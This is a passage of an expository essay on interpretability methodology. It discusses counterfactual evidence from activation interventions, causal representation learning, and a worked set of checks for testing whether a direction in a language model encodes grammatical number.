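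This seems too strict for questions about activations. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without a drug can't observe everything else that affected the patient. A researcher studying a network has all the other influences on its output, namely the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to pick the next word. The researcher can therefore find out exactly what the network would have done with different activations at layer 5 by replacing them and running the same prompt again. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its checklist for researchers counts interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, but according to an appendix they fall short of it.

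The objection is stronger when the question is about content. To find out what the model would have output if it had represented the tower as being in Rome, researchers have to know which activations encode the location and what should stay the same, and rerunning the prompt doesn't reveal either.

Joshi and colleagues also had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. They report that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. When seven models applied the same rules, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. The figure also depends heavily on how the rules treat single words. Under these rules, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, although the paper's checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of ambiguous language, and say it doesn't show that the findings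 are unreliable.

### Learning from what varies separately

Their remedy comes from causal representation learning, which studies when the variables behind some data can be recovered from it. In general they can't be, because a mixture of the variables may fit the data equally well. Recovering them requires extra assumptions, usually about how the variables change.

Suppose an activation is h = n·u + t·v, where n is a noun's grammatical number, t is the tense, and u and v are unknown directions. The difference between two sentences' activations lies along u if they differ only in number, and along v if they differ only in tense. But if every pair differs in both by the same amount, every difference lies along u + v, and no amount of such data can separate u from v. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of sentences without being told what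 changed. If the changes vary enough, the method provably recovers the separate concepts, except for their order and scale.

Researchers can easily vary number and tense separately, because they can write sentences that change one but not the other. This is harder when they don't know which properties to separate. In Othello, changing a disc's colour on black's turn always changes both "black" and "mine", so pairs of positions from black's turns alone could not have shown that the network uses "mine" rather than "black".

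The equation also assumes that number adds the same vector in every context. Small recurrent networks with onion codes violate this assumption because the scale of a symbol's vector depends on its position. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only what the activations contain. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the model uses a recovered concept still requires an intervention, and that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures in advance. The framework may be most useful in practice for deciding which sentences to collect.

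### Checking a direction for grammatical number

Suppose researchers claim that a direction w represents grammatical number in a language model. To find it, they subtracted the average activation at singular subjects from the average at plural ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then swap the component along w between two sentences:

h′ = h + (w · (h_source − h))w.

With "The key" as the base and "The dogs" as the source, the model's most likely next word changes from "is" to "are". This is some evidence for the claim, but the claim could still be wrong in several ways.

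The direction w may fit only the nouns used to find it, or it may just raise the logit of "are". To rule out both possibilities, the researchers need to test it on held-out nouns and verbs. If w represents grammatical number, the same swap should also change the model's prediction from "has" to "have" and from "was" to "were".

Perhaps any change to the vector would disturb the verb. Researchers can test this by swapping along random directions, but they should enlarge the random changes to match the size of the real one. Without this scaling, a swap along a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions typically moves the vector by only about 4% of the distance between the two activations, which would probably do nothing even in a very fragile model.

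A flexible search might create the effect by itself, as the non-linear alignment maps did in Pythia models with random weights. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network, including the search for the direction w, can rule this out. This check matters more for a direction found by gradient descent than for a difference of averages, because gradient descent has more freedom to fit the desired answers.

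A selectivity check tests whether the swap transfers more than number. After the swap, the model should still treat the subject as a key, not a dog, and "was" should become "were", not "are". If the subject's meaning or the tense also changes, w is not specific to number.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained small networks with 192 hidden numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. A single edit within four dimensions could change an object's velocity, and the network then continued the new motion for 12 steps without further help. These velocity edits passed comparisons with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. They also met a requirement, set in advance, to work in at least two of three newly trained networks. Edits to an object's position failed the selectivity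 checks, so Liu and Chen limited their claim to velocity.

*Natural activations.* The swap might work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, like the patch through a dormant unit. To check for this, researchers can compare the edited run on "The key" with an ordinary run on "The keys". If w carries number in normal use, later layers should respond similarly in both runs. If the edit produces "are" through components that hardly react to real plurals, it has probably created a new route.

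*A rival hypothesis.* The direction may carry something that usually goes together with grammatical number, such as how many things the noun refers to. Most nouns can't separate the two, but some can. "Scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair, and "furniture" is singular even when there are many pieces. The two hypotheses therefore predict different verbs:

| Swap | If w carries grammatical number | If w carries the number of things |
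|---|---|---|
| From "The scissors" (one pair) into "The key" | are | is |
| From "The furniture" (many pieces) into "The keys" | is | are |

Another possible explanation is that w encodes the form of the coming verb, not the number of the noun. The prompt "The horse hurt" can help test this, because "hurt" has the same past-tense form for one horse or several. If swapping in a plural value at "horse" makes the model continue with "themselves" instead of "itself", w affects more than the form of a verb.

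Of these checks, only testing a rival hypothesis bears directly on what the direction represents. A direction for the number of things could pass all the others, because they use ordinary nouns, for which both hypotheses predict the same verb.

### Should independent methods agree?

All of these checks depend on the same kind of edit, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Vilas and colleagues (2024) draw on cognitive neuroscience to argue for relying on agreement between independent methods. If two methods each confirm a false claim one time in five, and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm it only one time in 25. If the errors have the same source, the rate stays at one in five.

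Many interpretability methods are less independent than they look. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so agreement between the two on the same prompts mainly shows that the approximation is good. The model's own mistakes, which involve no edit, would be better evidence for the claim about number. When the model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", the activation at "key" may lie on the plural side of w. If it lies there much more often than when the model gets the verb right, that is a different kind of support for the claim. The claim may still be true without this difference, because the error could arise in a later layer.

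Mace doubts that different methods in neuroscience converge on the same patterns. In artificial networks, every method can use exactly the same activations, but researchers still have to decide how similar two results must be to count as agreement. In the transformers trained on variants of Othello, for example, directions that were only moderately similar worked nearly equally well for editing. These results agree if researchers compare the effects of the edits, but might not if they compare the directions.
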